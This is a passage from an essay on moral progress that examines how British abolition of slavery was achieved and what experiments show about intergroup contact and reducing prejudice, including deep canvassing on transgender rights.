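Anderson's main example of bias is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who published an attack on slavery in 1781. Condorcet held that slavery violated human rights, yet he wanted to end it over several decades. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* sets out Anderson's case before criticizing it. According to Tam, Condorcet imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and he thought their former masters could teach them to handle freedom. He asked for no such delay in giving women equal rights. Anderson concludes that he had the right principle but distorted the facts because he was privileged and isolated from the people he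 was writing about.

The comparison with women isn't quite fair. Owners had fortunes invested in slaves, and gradual emancipation was a way to win their consent, as Anderson says it was in much of Latin America. Nobody stood to lose a comparable fortune if women could vote. Condorcet may have favored a gradual scheme out of political calculation as well as bias.

Anderson's best example of contention is escape. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. She replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not move south in any numbers to become slaves. She compares contention to a placebo-controlled drug trial, which can still give the wrong answer but deserves more trust than a doctor's hopes.

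Movements can also serve bad causes. Anderson (2014) accepts this in *Interview by Simon Cushing* when Cushing mentions that the American gun lobby has borrowed the abolitionists' methods. She suggests asking whether a movement is speaking truth to power. But some victims can't contest their own treatment. If only those hurt by a rule could correct it, nobody would have learned that it was wrong to mistreat infants or animals, and many countries have laws against both. So the theory has to allow for people who speak for others, as most of the British campaigners did.

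### How opposition became a movement

The historian Christopher Brown finds it easy to explain why people disliked slavery. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he points out that late Roman thinkers already considered it contrary to nature. But before the eighteenth century, critics challenged particular abuses, such as Spain's enslavement of Native Americans, and nobody organized to abolish slavery everywhere. Brown compares this to his own diet, since he eats a lot of meat even though he considers the ethical grounds for doing so indefensible.

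The Society of Friends, or Quakers, was the first community to question slavery consistently. From the 1680s, some members argued that owning slaves was incompatible with Quaker pacifism and humility. The Quakers had no priesthood that could declare these members unorthodox, so the argument continued for decades. By the 1770s a slaveholder could no longer remain a Quaker. Quaker slaveholders gave up something valuable after a long moral argument, though they were also protecting their identity as a group and faced expulsion if they refused.

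The same argument failed among the Quakers of Barbados. In most of the northern colonies, slaves made up about 5 to 10 percent of the population and did the same work as poor whites. In Barbados the whole economy depended on slaves, and the island's few Quaker dissenters soon fell silent. This comparison supports Anderson's claim about power and bias, because people who shared a religion divided according to what they stood to lose.

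Quakers in London readily condemned slaveholding, since hardly any of them owned slaves. But when American Quakers asked them to lobby Parliament, the wealthy and well-connected among them refused because they didn't want to attract controversy. The Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet did more than anyone else to spread the antislavery message beyond the Quakers. He sent pamphlets and books all over the colonies and England, and most antislavery writers of the next two decades followed his example. When American colonists began to claim natural rights against Parliament, Benezet asked about the natural rights of slaves.

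The quarrel between Britain and its colonies then made slavery a useful political accusation. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves. The colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves there. According to Brown, neither side intended to free anyone, but both had started to describe slavery as somebody's fault, where people had once seen it as the way of the world. If supporting slavery was shameful, people and nations could show virtue and earn prestige by opposing it. Brown's book *Moral Capital* is named after this prestige.

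Lord Mansfield had already strengthened the contrast in 1772, when he ruled in the case of James Somerset that an owner could not force a slave to leave England. Many people took the ruling to mean that English law did not recognize slavery at all. After Britain lost the American war, some of its elite began to ask what had gone wrong with the empire, and a few partly blamed the slave trade.

### Petitions and sugar

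In 1787 a small group, mostly Quakers, founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. The society did not yet campaign against slavery itself. Thomas Clarkson, a young Anglican, became its traveling organizer. Brown set out to write a history without heroes but came to think Clarkson was essential, because he was the first to imagine a national public campaign against the trade and worked on almost nothing else until 1807.

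By the end of 1788, campaigners had sent Parliament 183 petitions, according to New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007). Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* records that 10,639 people signed in Manchester, more than a fifth of the town's population. A second drive in 1792 produced 519 petitions, 185 of them from Scotland. It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* gives much of the credit for the Scottish petitions to William Dickson, who toured the country for three months that year. He had been secretary to the governor of Barbados for thirteen years and could describe the plantations from memory. About 400,000 people signed in 1792 (Oldfield 1998, *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery*), and most of them could not vote.

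Almost all of the original petitions are lost, many of them probably in the fire that destroyed the Houses of Parliament in 1834, so historians can't check who signed. Huzzey, in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, gets around this by studying the organizers in one port, Plymouth, where the town's records survive. A petition there usually went through these stages:

1. A few men met privately to draft resolutions and decide who would speak.
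2. They signed a requisition, a formal request for the mayor to call a public meeting.
3. The mayor called the meeting, and the town often printed his reply with the signers' names.
4. The meeting approved a petition, which a much wider range of people then signed.

The organizers were not radicals. Sir William Elford, who chaired the first Plymouth committee, was a banker who later helped suppress the Irish rebellion of 1798. Attorneys supplied nearly a quarter of the signatures on the largest surviving requisition. Women's names don't appear on the requisitions, but women gave money from the start, and a maidservant from a nearby village contributed a few shillings. Huzzey suggests that a printed requisition advertised its signers' virtue, as Brown's theory would predict.

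Plymouth also produced the campaign's most famous image. Clarkson visited in November 1788 and encouraged the townspeople to form a committee. Its members turned a description of the Liverpool slave ship *Brookes* from parliamentary hearings into a diagram of Africans packed between the decks, which the London society quickly reproduced. The diagram showed people what a voyage was like, which they had to know before they could apply a principle about cruelty to it, though it made no new moral claim.

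Former slaves testified too. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano belonged to a group of black abolitionists called the Sons of Africa, and both published books. Cugoano wanted to end slavery as well as the trade, a position few of his British allies had yet taken.

At the height of the campaign, around 300,000 people gave up sugar, though this figure seems to go back to Clarkson's estimate, so it deserves some caution. New Internationalist reports that sales fell by a third. Some sellers began to label their sugar as the produce of free labor. Giving up sugar took a small sacrifice every day, which made it more believable evidence of opposition than signing a petition.

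### Why Parliament took twenty years

In April 1791 the House of Commons rejected a motion to abolish the slave trade by 163 votes to 88. A year later, after receiving the new petitions, the House voted by 230 to 85 to end the trade gradually. The petitions probably account for part of this swing, but the word "gradually" also made the motion easier to support. The measure then stalled in the House of Lords (Anthis and Anthis 2017, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*).

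Planters, merchants and shipowners fought back with petitions, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*. Tam notes that they avoided the subject of morality and argued that Britain could not afford to end the slave trade. Apparently they thought they would lose a moral argument in Parliament, but the economic argument was enough to prevent abolition in the 1790s.

Popular support could also hurt the campaign. Britain was at war with revolutionary France from 1793, and a petition with 8,000 names from Sheffield, a town with restless workers, could frighten ministers more than it impressed them. The campaign went quiet for most of a decade.

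Parliament abolished the slave trade after a change of government that had nothing to do with slavery. When William Pitt died in 1806, the new ministry included several longtime opponents of the trade, and abolition was one of the few things its members agreed on. The Commons passed the bill in February 1807 by 283 votes to 16, without a petition drive on the scale of 1792. The ministry fell a month later. If Pitt had lived a few more years, abolition might have had to wait for another chance like this, but the movement had kept the issue alive for two decades and was ready when the chance came.

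### Revolt and emancipation

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rebelled in 1791, decades before Parliament abolished slavery. By 1794 they had compelled France to abolish it throughout its colonies. Napoleon later sent an army under General Leclerc to retake control. Leclerc promised to subdue the colony within two weeks, but nine months later he and tens of thousands of his soldiers were dead, according to the CARICOM Reparations Commission's *The End of the Plantocracy*. In 1804 the victors founded Haiti, and its constitution abolished slavery. They won because the French army could not defeat them, and they did not need to persuade France that slavery was wrong, but the fighting killed enormous numbers of people.

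Slavery continued in Britain's colonies after 1807, and slaveholders did well in Parliament for the next quarter of a century. When governments proposed to regulate slavery, the slaveholders' allies helped write the regulations. Abolitionists returned to petitioning in 1814, but mainly to stop France from reviving its slave trade, a demand that even Caribbean planters could support. A new national society, founded in 1823, asked for slavery to end gradually, and the 1826 requisition in Plymouth asked only for its "mitigation."

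On Christmas Day 1831, Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon, led tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica in a strike. Two days later some of them began to set fire to the estates. The authorities suppressed the rising after about a week, and the planters' militia took revenge. The authorities executed several hundred enslaved people after courts-martial.

In 1832 the Reform Act redrew the constituencies and gave more men the vote, so the next Parliament contained far fewer supporters of the slaveholders. It passed the Abolition Act in 1833. The Jamaican revolt and the reform came so close together that nobody can say how much each contributed. A revolt in Barbados in 1816 had not led to emancipation, but Parliament had not yet been reformed. The Jamaican revolt probably convinced some members that keeping slavery would lead to more deaths and expense than ending it.

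The Act freed more than 800,000 people, though not at once. It paid their owners £20 million and paid the freed people nothing. *A Mighty Experiment* (Griffith-Hughes, 2003) puts the share for Jamaica's planters at £6 million. Brown attributes the payment to Parliament's respect for property. Owners saw emancipation as confiscation, and many members who disliked slavery worried about what the government might confiscate next.

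Most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for four to six years, depending on their occupation. Special magistrates now had the power to punish them. According to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, the Act also banned the tactics workers could have used to bargain. Another campaign in Britain helped end apprenticeship early, in 1838.

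### Force at sea

Other countries' ships continued the slave trade after Britain banned its own from it. From 1808 the Royal Navy patrolled the West African coast, and over about sixty years it captured some 1,600 ships and freed roughly 150,000 people. Britain pressed other governments to sign treaties that let its officers search their ships. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831 but ignored the ban. It shut the trade down soon after British warships entered its harbors in 1850 to seize slave ships.

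The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867, including lost business as well as spending on patrols. They also estimated that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. They attribute Britain's persistence to domestic politics. Religious reformers wanted to cleanse their own nation of sin, and because neither party had a secure majority in Parliament, governments often needed the reformers' votes.

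Abolitionists disagreed about the navy's patrols. Clarkson had once pictured their movement as many streams joining into a single river. *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (Voluntary Action History Society, 2013) describes how it split up again after 1833. One of the resulting groups was the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, founded in 1839 with strong Quaker support. It accepted only peaceful methods and opposed the patrols. Some of the sharpest critics of how Britain was spreading abolition thus came from the Quaker tradition, which had done most to start the movement.

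The patrols and even the Jamaican revolt involved little force compared with slavery, in which owners kept control by whipping and mutilation. Still, Britain needed courts, magistrates and warships to deal with the people the campaigners had failed to persuade.

### What free labor tested

For Anderson, emancipation was also an experiment. Abolitionists had promised that free people would work productively for wages, which planters denied. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Anderson finds that in each country the freed people won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them on moral argument alone.

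In Haiti, former slaves had to win their freedom from their own leaders. Toussaint Louverture, himself a former slave, ordered plantation workers back to the estates where they had lived before abolition. The army would deal with anyone who refused, according to *Freedoms Won*. To many workers, freedom meant farming their own land and selling what they grew, and plantation work still looked like slavery. Alexandre Pétion began to divide up the estates in the south in 1809, and the north followed about ten years later. By 1840 Haiti was a nation of free peasants. Toussaint's policy fits Anderson's view that bias comes with power, whoever holds it. But he also needed to export crops to pay for soldiers, and the French did come back.

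The British colonies provided something closer to a controlled test of Condorcet's prediction that immediate emancipation would be a disaster. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed all its slaves at once in 1834, and King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* reports that this was a success. In Jamaica, where about half of the empire's slaves lived, apprenticeship satisfied hardly anyone, because workers wanted complete freedom and planters resented the magistrates. Antigua is good evidence that Condorcet was wrong, but it isn't decisive, because the estates owned nearly all the land on that small island and most people had little choice but to work for them.

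After 1838, many Jamaicans worked fewer hours on the estates and spent more time on their own plots, and sugar production fell. Planters had predicted that little work would get done, and Brown thinks they were largely right. Anderson argues that people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. White observers blamed laziness, and white abolitionists who admired a man for being his own boss failed to recognize the same ambition in a former slave.

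In the United States, many planters wanted freed people to keep working in supervised gangs, but many families refused. The usual compromise was sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the owner part of the crop. It gave families more control over their working day but often kept them in debt. American abolitionists had been watching the West Indies, and Gabriel (2023), in *The Experiment and Its Challenges*, argues that black West Indians' demands forced these abolitionists to see the limits of thinking about freedom only as free labor.

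An experiment in living is therefore less like a drug trial than Anderson's comparison suggests. Researchers in a drug trial agree beforehand on what counts as success. Planters judged emancipation by how much sugar was produced, while freed people cared more about who controlled their time. Anderson replies that everyone affected has to help interpret the results. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't settle the moral question by itself, because people first have to accept that a freed worker's judgment of his own life is evidence.

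### Why Britain, and why then

Evidence that British slavery was still expanding has undermined Eric Williams's economic theory of abolition, and Seymour Drescher argued that abolition was closer to economic suicide. In 1814 the statistician Patrick Colquhoun estimated that the British Empire held 1.15 million slaves, more than it had held when the American Revolution began. People who had invested in slavery still had confidence in the business, and Brown knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave it up because it had become unprofitable.

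Economic change could have mattered in a less direct way. Commerce gave Britain the lawyers, newspapers and meeting halls that abolitionists used. Plymouth founded a medical society in 1794, a public library in 1810 and a law society in 1815, and men from such institutions organized the town's petitions. Huzzey therefore thinks historians should look at the growth of town life as a cause.

Brown argues that abolition could easily not have happened. He thinks the least likely step was that a movement would form at all. Once one existed, and each new generation took up the cause, a law against the trade or slavery became far more likely. Without the movement, he sees no reason why slavery could not have lasted into the twentieth century.

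He admits that nobody can prove this. He also describes another way a movement might have started. Evangelical preachers wanted to teach slaves to read the Bible, and planters kept obstructing them, which turned some of the preachers against slavery. If Quakers were not the only possible source, abolition depended less on luck than Brown's account of Benezet and Clarkson might suggest. Haiti is also a reason for doubt, since slavery ended there without a British movement. But one successful revolution, in unusual circumstances, doesn't show that slavery would have ended everywhere.

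Other explanations concern what the British public thought it was defending. In *The Honor Code*, Appiah argues that slavery insulted everyone who worked with their hands, so British workers opposed it partly to defend their own dignity. The enormous petition from Manchester is consistent with this, but without the signature sheets nobody can tell how many signers were workers or what moved them. Tam emphasizes national honor. Abolitionists addressed their readers as Britons and called the planters "colonials," as if slavery were a foreign corruption of English liberty. She sees this as reasoning about who "we" are, which she thinks moves people when a universal principle does not.

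Tam also uses the British campaign to criticize Anderson's theory, which calls for an equal contest between slaves and slaveholders. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and Equiano and Cugoano were part of a small minority, so the movement was not such a contest. That criticism is right about 1787 to 1807, the period Tam considers. It applies less to the later campaign, because by 1833 Parliament had to deal with what enslaved people in Jamaica had done.

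She also objects that the British public knew slavery was evil long before the movement began, so there was no moral mistake to correct. Her own evidence is mixed. She quotes the writer Robert Bisset, who recalled in 1805 that the whole nation had once approved of slavery, and that even the enemies of arbitrary power had never questioned whether it was just. Davis likewise doubted that most Britons had heard the case against it. Many people probably felt uneasy about slavery without believing it was an injustice Britain was responsible for.

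Brown offers a simpler explanation for the petitions. Signing one required no sacrifice, because slavery was overseas and few signers knew a slaveholder. This explains why support spread quickly, but not why Britain went on to spend 1.8 percent of its income on the cause for sixty years. By then, opposition to slavery had become part of how the British saw themselves, and a government that abandoned it would have suffered politically.

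Most slaveholders did not change their minds. On Anderson's theory, contention should make the powerful see what they had been unable to see. In Britain it mainly persuaded people with little at stake, who then outvoted the owners and compensated them. The history supports her second premise better than her fourth, because the owners' bias lasted through the whole campaign.

### Whether argument did anything

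Several philosophers think that this kind of history underrates argument. In *The Expanding Circle*, Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator. People who justify their conduct to their own group have to appeal to standards that are not merely selfish, and those standards can lead them to conclusions they did not intend. The American colonists are a good example. They claimed natural rights in a dispute over taxes, and Benezet and others pointed out that the claim applied to slaves too. Yet philosophers had written about natural rights for centuries without applying them to slaves, and most of the colonists who claimed those rights found a way to avoid that conclusion.

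Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that moral opinion across the world has moved toward treating people as equals, and that the best explanation is that people have gradually come closer to the moral truth. Slavery is one of his main examples. Agreement among many countries would be strong evidence for this explanation if each had reached its conclusion independently. But Brazil closed its slave trade while British warships were in its harbors, so its decision is weak evidence that Brazilians had discovered a moral truth.

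Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give argument a more conditional role in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They think people can reason their way to including outsiders, but are much more likely to do so when they feel safe. This explains well why Quakers listened to the case against slavery in Pennsylvania, where they could give it up without ruining themselves, but stopped listening in Barbados, where giving it up would have ruined them.

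In *Making Space for Justice*, Michele Moody-Adams rejects the choice between movements and moral reasoning. She treats movements as a source of moral knowledge, which they reach through what she calls engaged moral inquiry. A movement has to convince people that a situation is unjust, that a reasonable remedy exists, and that the remedy is achievable. Each of these tasks requires reasons as well as large numbers of supporters. She also thinks movements have taught philosophers that justice demands both compassion and respect. White abolitionists were better at compassion. Dickson handed out pottery cameos, and the best-known design showed a chained African on his knees, asking whether he was not a man and a brother. Black abolitionists replied that they wanted rights, not pity.

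That reply was an argument about who counted and what they were owed. Richards (1993) makes a similar case about the United States, where he argues that abolitionists met the rigorous demands of public reason by giving reasons that any citizen could assess. Contention also depended on reasons. An escape was evidence against the claim that slaves were content, but only for someone prepared to draw that conclusion.

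Argument affected the course of the campaign, but it was not enough on its own. It changed what Pennsylvania's Quakers did before there was any public movement, and it left the planters in Parliament without a moral defense they were willing to use. However, it failed wherever people's livelihoods depended on slavery, and in 1792 it persuaded the Commons without ending the trade.

Organization can't explain what the campaigners asked for. Petitioners in Plymouth used much the same methods for forty years, with a requisition, a meeting in the Guildhall and sheets of signatures, but their demands changed. In 1814 they wanted France to stop trading in slaves, and by 1831 they were asking Britain to free its own slaves, which Cugoano had argued for in 1787.

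## Contact between groups: what experiments and the gay rights record show

Most of the Britons who signed petitions against slavery had probably never met a slave, while the planters who defended it lived among hundreds. This counts against the popular idea that people come to care about those they have excluded once they get to know them. Since the 1930s, psychologists have tested a narrower claim, the contact hypothesis, that contact between groups reduces prejudice under suitable conditions.

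### Allport's conditions

The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the hypothesis its standard form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). According to Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, he drew on early studies suggesting that desegregated housing and workplaces had made white Americans less prejudiced against black people. But he warned that if contact stayed casual, "the more contact the more trouble," and he worried that it could confirm the existing hierarchy. He thought it would work best under four conditions:

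1. The two groups have equal status in the situation, whatever their status elsewhere.
2. They share a goal.
3. They cooperate to reach it.
4. Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Allport thought contact worked mainly by teaching people about the other group. American reformers of his time held "Brotherhood Dinners" every February so that guests could discover how similar they were. Later psychologists suggested that contact also makes people less anxious about dealing with the other group and better able to take its perspective.

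Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, compared these explanations using 54 studies. If contact works by reducing anxiety, people with more contact should be less anxious, and among people with equal contact, the less anxious should be less prejudiced. Multiplying the strengths of these two links gives the part of the association between contact and prejudice that anxiety accounts for, which is about 31 percent by their figures. Empathy accounts for about 30 percent and knowledge for only 6 percent. The three overlap, so the shares can't be added. These are correlations, and people who were less prejudiced to begin with may have been less anxious for that reason. Still, the dinners were probably aimed at the weakest of the three mechanisms.

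### From surveys to preregistered trials

For years most psychologists considered the contact hypothesis proven, largely because of *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006). It combined 515 studies with about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.21, equivalent to a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations.

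The association between contact and prejudice was strongest, at −0.28, where participants had no choice about meeting the other group. This is good evidence against the objection that tolerant people seek out contact, which would have made the association strongest where participants could choose. But only about 5 percent of the studies assigned contact at random, and just eight of those measured prejudice a day or more afterward.

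Paluck, Green and Green therefore analyzed only randomized experiments that measured effects after a delay. They found 27, of which 24 showed a positive effect. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, almost the same as before. However, the larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results were never published. When Paluck, Green and Green projected the trend to an infinitely large study, the effect was about zero, though with a wide margin of error. Only three experiments had a pre-analysis plan, in which researchers commit in advance to how they will analyze the data. The average effect in those three was 0.016. None of the 27 tested racial or ethnic contact among people over 25, although adult racial prejudice was what had first interested policymakers.

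Three experiments are too few to settle the question, but many more have followed. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched the public registries where researchers post their plans and found 53 suitable experiments. He obtained results for 41 of them, with 39,623 participants in 23 countries, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named in advance as primary. In the 25 experiments that isolated the effect of contact, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 percent.

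The in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the others, and those that also lasted at least four hours had an average effect of about 0.05. In Norway, researchers randomly assigned army recruits to shared rooms for eight weeks of boot camp, where the soldiers had the same rank, worked for the same unit and obeyed the same officers. Living with ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic but not their view of whether immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who roomed with women became more egalitarian, but the difference had disappeared six months later. In Afghanistan, a vocational program in which locals spent more than 300 hours with migrants had no effect on how the locals treated migrants or what they thought of them.

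Contact can also backfire. Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future contact programs will have a negative effect. At a summer camp in India, Hindu boys on teams that were half Muslim were less willing to play with a Muslim stranger afterward than Hindu boys on teams that were one-fifth Muslim. But the camp as a whole, which included lectures on an inclusive idea of the nation, improved relations compared with no camp.

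### Teammates and opponents

Two sports experiments suggest where the effect of contact disappears. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa 2020) reports on an experiment in northern Iraq with Christian amateur teams whose players the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Many of these players believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped the attackers. For a two-month league, each team was randomly assigned either three extra Muslim players, who had also fled the Islamic State, or three extra Christian players.

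Within the league, the Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize and 13 points more willing to join a mixed team next season. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Part of that last increase came from old teammates staying together, but 15 percent of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslims.

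Mousa also measured what players did away from the field. She gave each of them a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, invited them to a mixed dinner with dancing, and let them donate their survey payment to a church or to a charity that served both religions. She found no detectable difference on any of these measures. The players were also no more comfortable with having Muslim neighbors, and they blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before. They did agree more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary, so they had accepted a general principle without applying it to strangers.

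Lowe's own experiment, *Types of Contact* (Lowe 2021), tested the condition of common goals directly. He randomly assigned men in Indian cricket leagues to single-caste or mixed-caste teams and also randomly assigned their opponents. Playing alongside men of other castes led to more friendships across caste lines, more efficient trading and less favoritism toward a player's own caste. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50 percent more players from other castes for a future match. Playing against other castes generally reduced contact across caste lines, though these estimates are less precise. Paying players for their individual performance instead of their team's made little difference, so a shared goal seems to help even when teammates compete to some extent.

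Contact tends to change attitudes and behavior toward the people met more than toward their group as a whole, which Lowe calls the generalization problem. In the few experiments that measured both, the effects were 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller for the whole group. One explanation is that people treat a likable teammate as an exception. To test this, Lowe and his colleagues had Hindus work for six days either with the same Muslim or with a different one each day. Working with one person produced stronger ties, while working with several changed participants' beliefs about Muslims in general, but neither changed how they behaved toward that wider group.

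These experiments could still miss the effect that matters most for a moral revolution, because they usually assign contact to individuals, who then go home to neighbors with the same expectations as before. If a social norm sustains the prejudice, changing a few people's feelings won't do much. In Nigeria, researchers instead assigned whole communities to a program for farmers and herders in conflict. Over 18 months, mixed committees spent $27,000 on projects such as boreholes, and mediators focused local leaders' attention on disputes. Attitudes improved even though most residents took no direct part. But the study included only 15 communities, and because the program did several things at once, contact may not have caused the improvement.

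### Same-sex relationships

Acceptance of same-sex relationships is the best historical case for contact, because the change was large and recent enough for pollsters to follow. In 1996, 27 percent of Americans thought same-sex marriage should be legal, according to Gallup figures in Newsday. Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* shows that support has been above half since the early 2010s, before the Supreme Court legalized such marriages nationwide in 2015. Support peaked at 71 percent in 2022 and 2023. The share of Americans who considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from about 40 percent in 2001 to 64 percent in 2024.

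Some of this rise happened because younger, more tolerant people replaced older ones, but a rough calculation suggests that replacement explains at most around two-thirds of it. About 45 percent of the adults living in the United States in 2022 had been under 18, or not yet born, in 1996. If 85 percent of them supported same-sex marriage and nobody older had changed their mind, leaving older adults' support at 27 percent, overall support would have been 0.45 × 85 + 0.55 × 27, or about 53 percent. The deaths of older opponents might add another few points. Even this estimate is too high, because it assumes that the younger supporters had supported same-sex marriage since reaching adulthood, when many of them must have changed their minds too.

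Coming out plausibly explains why they did. Parents who learn that a son is gay have known him all his life, and colleagues already know whether he is good at his job. He has standing with them before they learn that he belongs to a group they look down on. They may still reject him, but they find it hard to believe that gay people are all strangers of a certain type. Since gay people are born into every kind of family, coming out also reaches people who would never volunteer for a contact program. Coming out could spread the way abandoning a convention does, because each person who comes out makes it a little safer for the next.

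The evidence that coming out caused the change is much weaker than the story suggests. A survey showing that people with gay friends are more accepting proves little, because gay people choose whom to tell and have good reason to tell tolerant people first. Researchers can't randomly assign someone's son to come out, so experiments have mostly used strangers. In one from 1986, a gay man answered questions for 90 minutes in a college class on "deviant behavior," and the 35 students were less hostile when researchers tested them within the hour. A 2006 review that Paluck, Green and Green cite found that no program to reduce prejudice against gay men and lesbians had good enough evidence to count even as probably effective.

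People's feelings also seem to have changed less than their opinions about the law. Broockman and Kalla (2016) report that Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians, measured on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. Over nearly the same years, support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter to about half. These figures are compatible, because a small rise in warmth can change the opinions of many people who were already close to changing their minds. But other causes may also have contributed, such as campaigners' arguments and people noticing that their neighbors no longer objected.

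Acceptance of same-sex relationships has fallen in the last few years, which is hard to explain by contact alone. Gallup found in May 2026 that support for same-sex marriage had fallen to 65 percent and that 62 percent considered gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable, the lowest figure since 2016. Fortune (2026) attributes most of the recent drop to Republicans, of whom only 37 percent now support same-sex marriage. Support should have kept rising as younger generations replaced older ones, so some supporters must have changed their minds. They presumably know as many gay people as they did in 2022, so party politics is a more likely cause than a loss of contact. If so, the acceptance that contact produces may be vulnerable to party politics.

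### Ten minutes at the door

Gay rights organizations also developed deep canvassing, a way to change minds that depends less on whom people know. A volunteer has a long, personal conversation with a voter at the door instead of reciting arguments. An article in *Science* reported on its use for same-sex marriage, but the journal later retracted the article. Broockman and Kalla then ran a new trial in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people.

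They mailed invitations to 68,378 voters, and 1,825 of them completed what looked like an unrelated opinion survey. The researchers randomly chose half for a conversation about transgender people and half for one about recycling, and 501 people came to the door. The conversation about transgender people took about ten minutes and had several steps:

1. The canvasser asked for the voter's opinion of the law and showed a video with arguments on both sides.
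2. The voter described a time when other people had judged them for being different.
3. The canvasser helped the voter connect that experience to what transgender people go through.
4. The voter said whether the conversation had changed their mind.

Afterward, voters felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people than the recycling group did. This difference was larger than the rise in warmth toward gay people from 1998 to 2012, and it was still there three months later, when the surveys ended. Support for the law also increased once the survey defined "transgender." An attack advertisement lowered support in both groups, but the difference remained.

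*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three larger trials by the same researchers, with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, about unauthorized immigrants, conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them, attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The two trials about transgender people found effects of 0.08 and 0.04, with the smaller effect coming from telephone calls. Lowe puts the Miami effect at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. He calculates that the later effects were about half that size, a smaller drop than the tr 's figures above suggest, but a campaign should still not expect to match the Miami result.

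Contact hardly explains these results. In Miami, both transgender and non-transgender canvassers succeeded. Lowe reanalyzed the data and found that meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 standard deviations at the first follow-up and had no clear effect after that. In the later trials too, it made no significant difference whether the canvasser belonged to the group under discussion. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separated the kinds of storytelling that earlier trials had combined and found the best support for "perspective-getting," in which the voter hears about the experiences of someone in the other group. If hearing the story is what matters, someone outside that group can tell it, perhaps even an AI system.

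People may not need to hear from an outsider. In an experiment in Chennai, India, participants were 32 percent less likely to hire a transgender worker than another worker to deliver groceries. The discrimination disappeared when participants discussed the choice with two neighbors beforehand, even though the discussions involved no contact with transgender people. Most of what the neighbors said was favorable, so each participant learned what people nearby would approve of, much like the Saudi men who learned how many others supported women's work.

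### Masters and slaves, husbands and wives

Contact under slavery and in marriage lasted far longer than in any experiment. Slaveholders' children often grew up in the care of enslaved women, and their parents spent every day among people they could sell. Pennsylvania's Quakers gave up slaveholding while those of Barbados did not, although the Barbados Quakers lived among far more slaves. Contact did not turn most planters into opponents, but it could give an opponent the knowledge he needed. William Dickson left Barbados after thirteen years and campaigned against the slave trade.

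A defender of Allport can reply that slavery met almost none of his conditions. The master set the goal and compelled the work, and the law upheld his rank. Marriage is a harder case because it lacked only equal status. A husband and wife usually wanted their children and farm to thrive, they cooperated every day, and law and religion approved of their living together. Yet for centuries most husbands saw nothing wrong with laws that gave them control of their wives' property and kept women from voting, which suggests that the other three conditions are not enough without equal status.

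The experiments give little support for singling out equal status. In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, programs with equal status did not reduce prejudice significantly more than programs without it. But nearly three-quarters of those programs met at least three of Allport's conditions, so it was hard to separate the effect of one from the others. Researchers also can't ethically create inequality as severe as slavery, so the inequalities they test are tiny. In an experiment in Mexico, supporters of rival parties answered trivia questions together for ten minutes. Some pairs heard that both partners' answers would count toward the reward, while others heard that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but only the effect of equal status lasted.

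*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* includes 39 samples that come closer to life in a shared household. Researchers assumed contact in these samples because people were in a close, continuing situation where they couldn't avoid one another. The correlation between contact and prejudice was only −0.13, about half as strong as where researchers observed the contact directly. Assuming contact is a crude measure, which may explain part of the difference.

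The usual measures of prejudice would also miss much of what was wrong. Many husbands loved their wives, and some masters were fond of particular slaves and freed them while keeping the rest. They might have scored high on a feeling thermometer. But they withheld recognition respect, and people can be very fond of someone without treating them as an equal. Anderson's kind master, for example, can think he would be content in a slave's place without disliking anyone.

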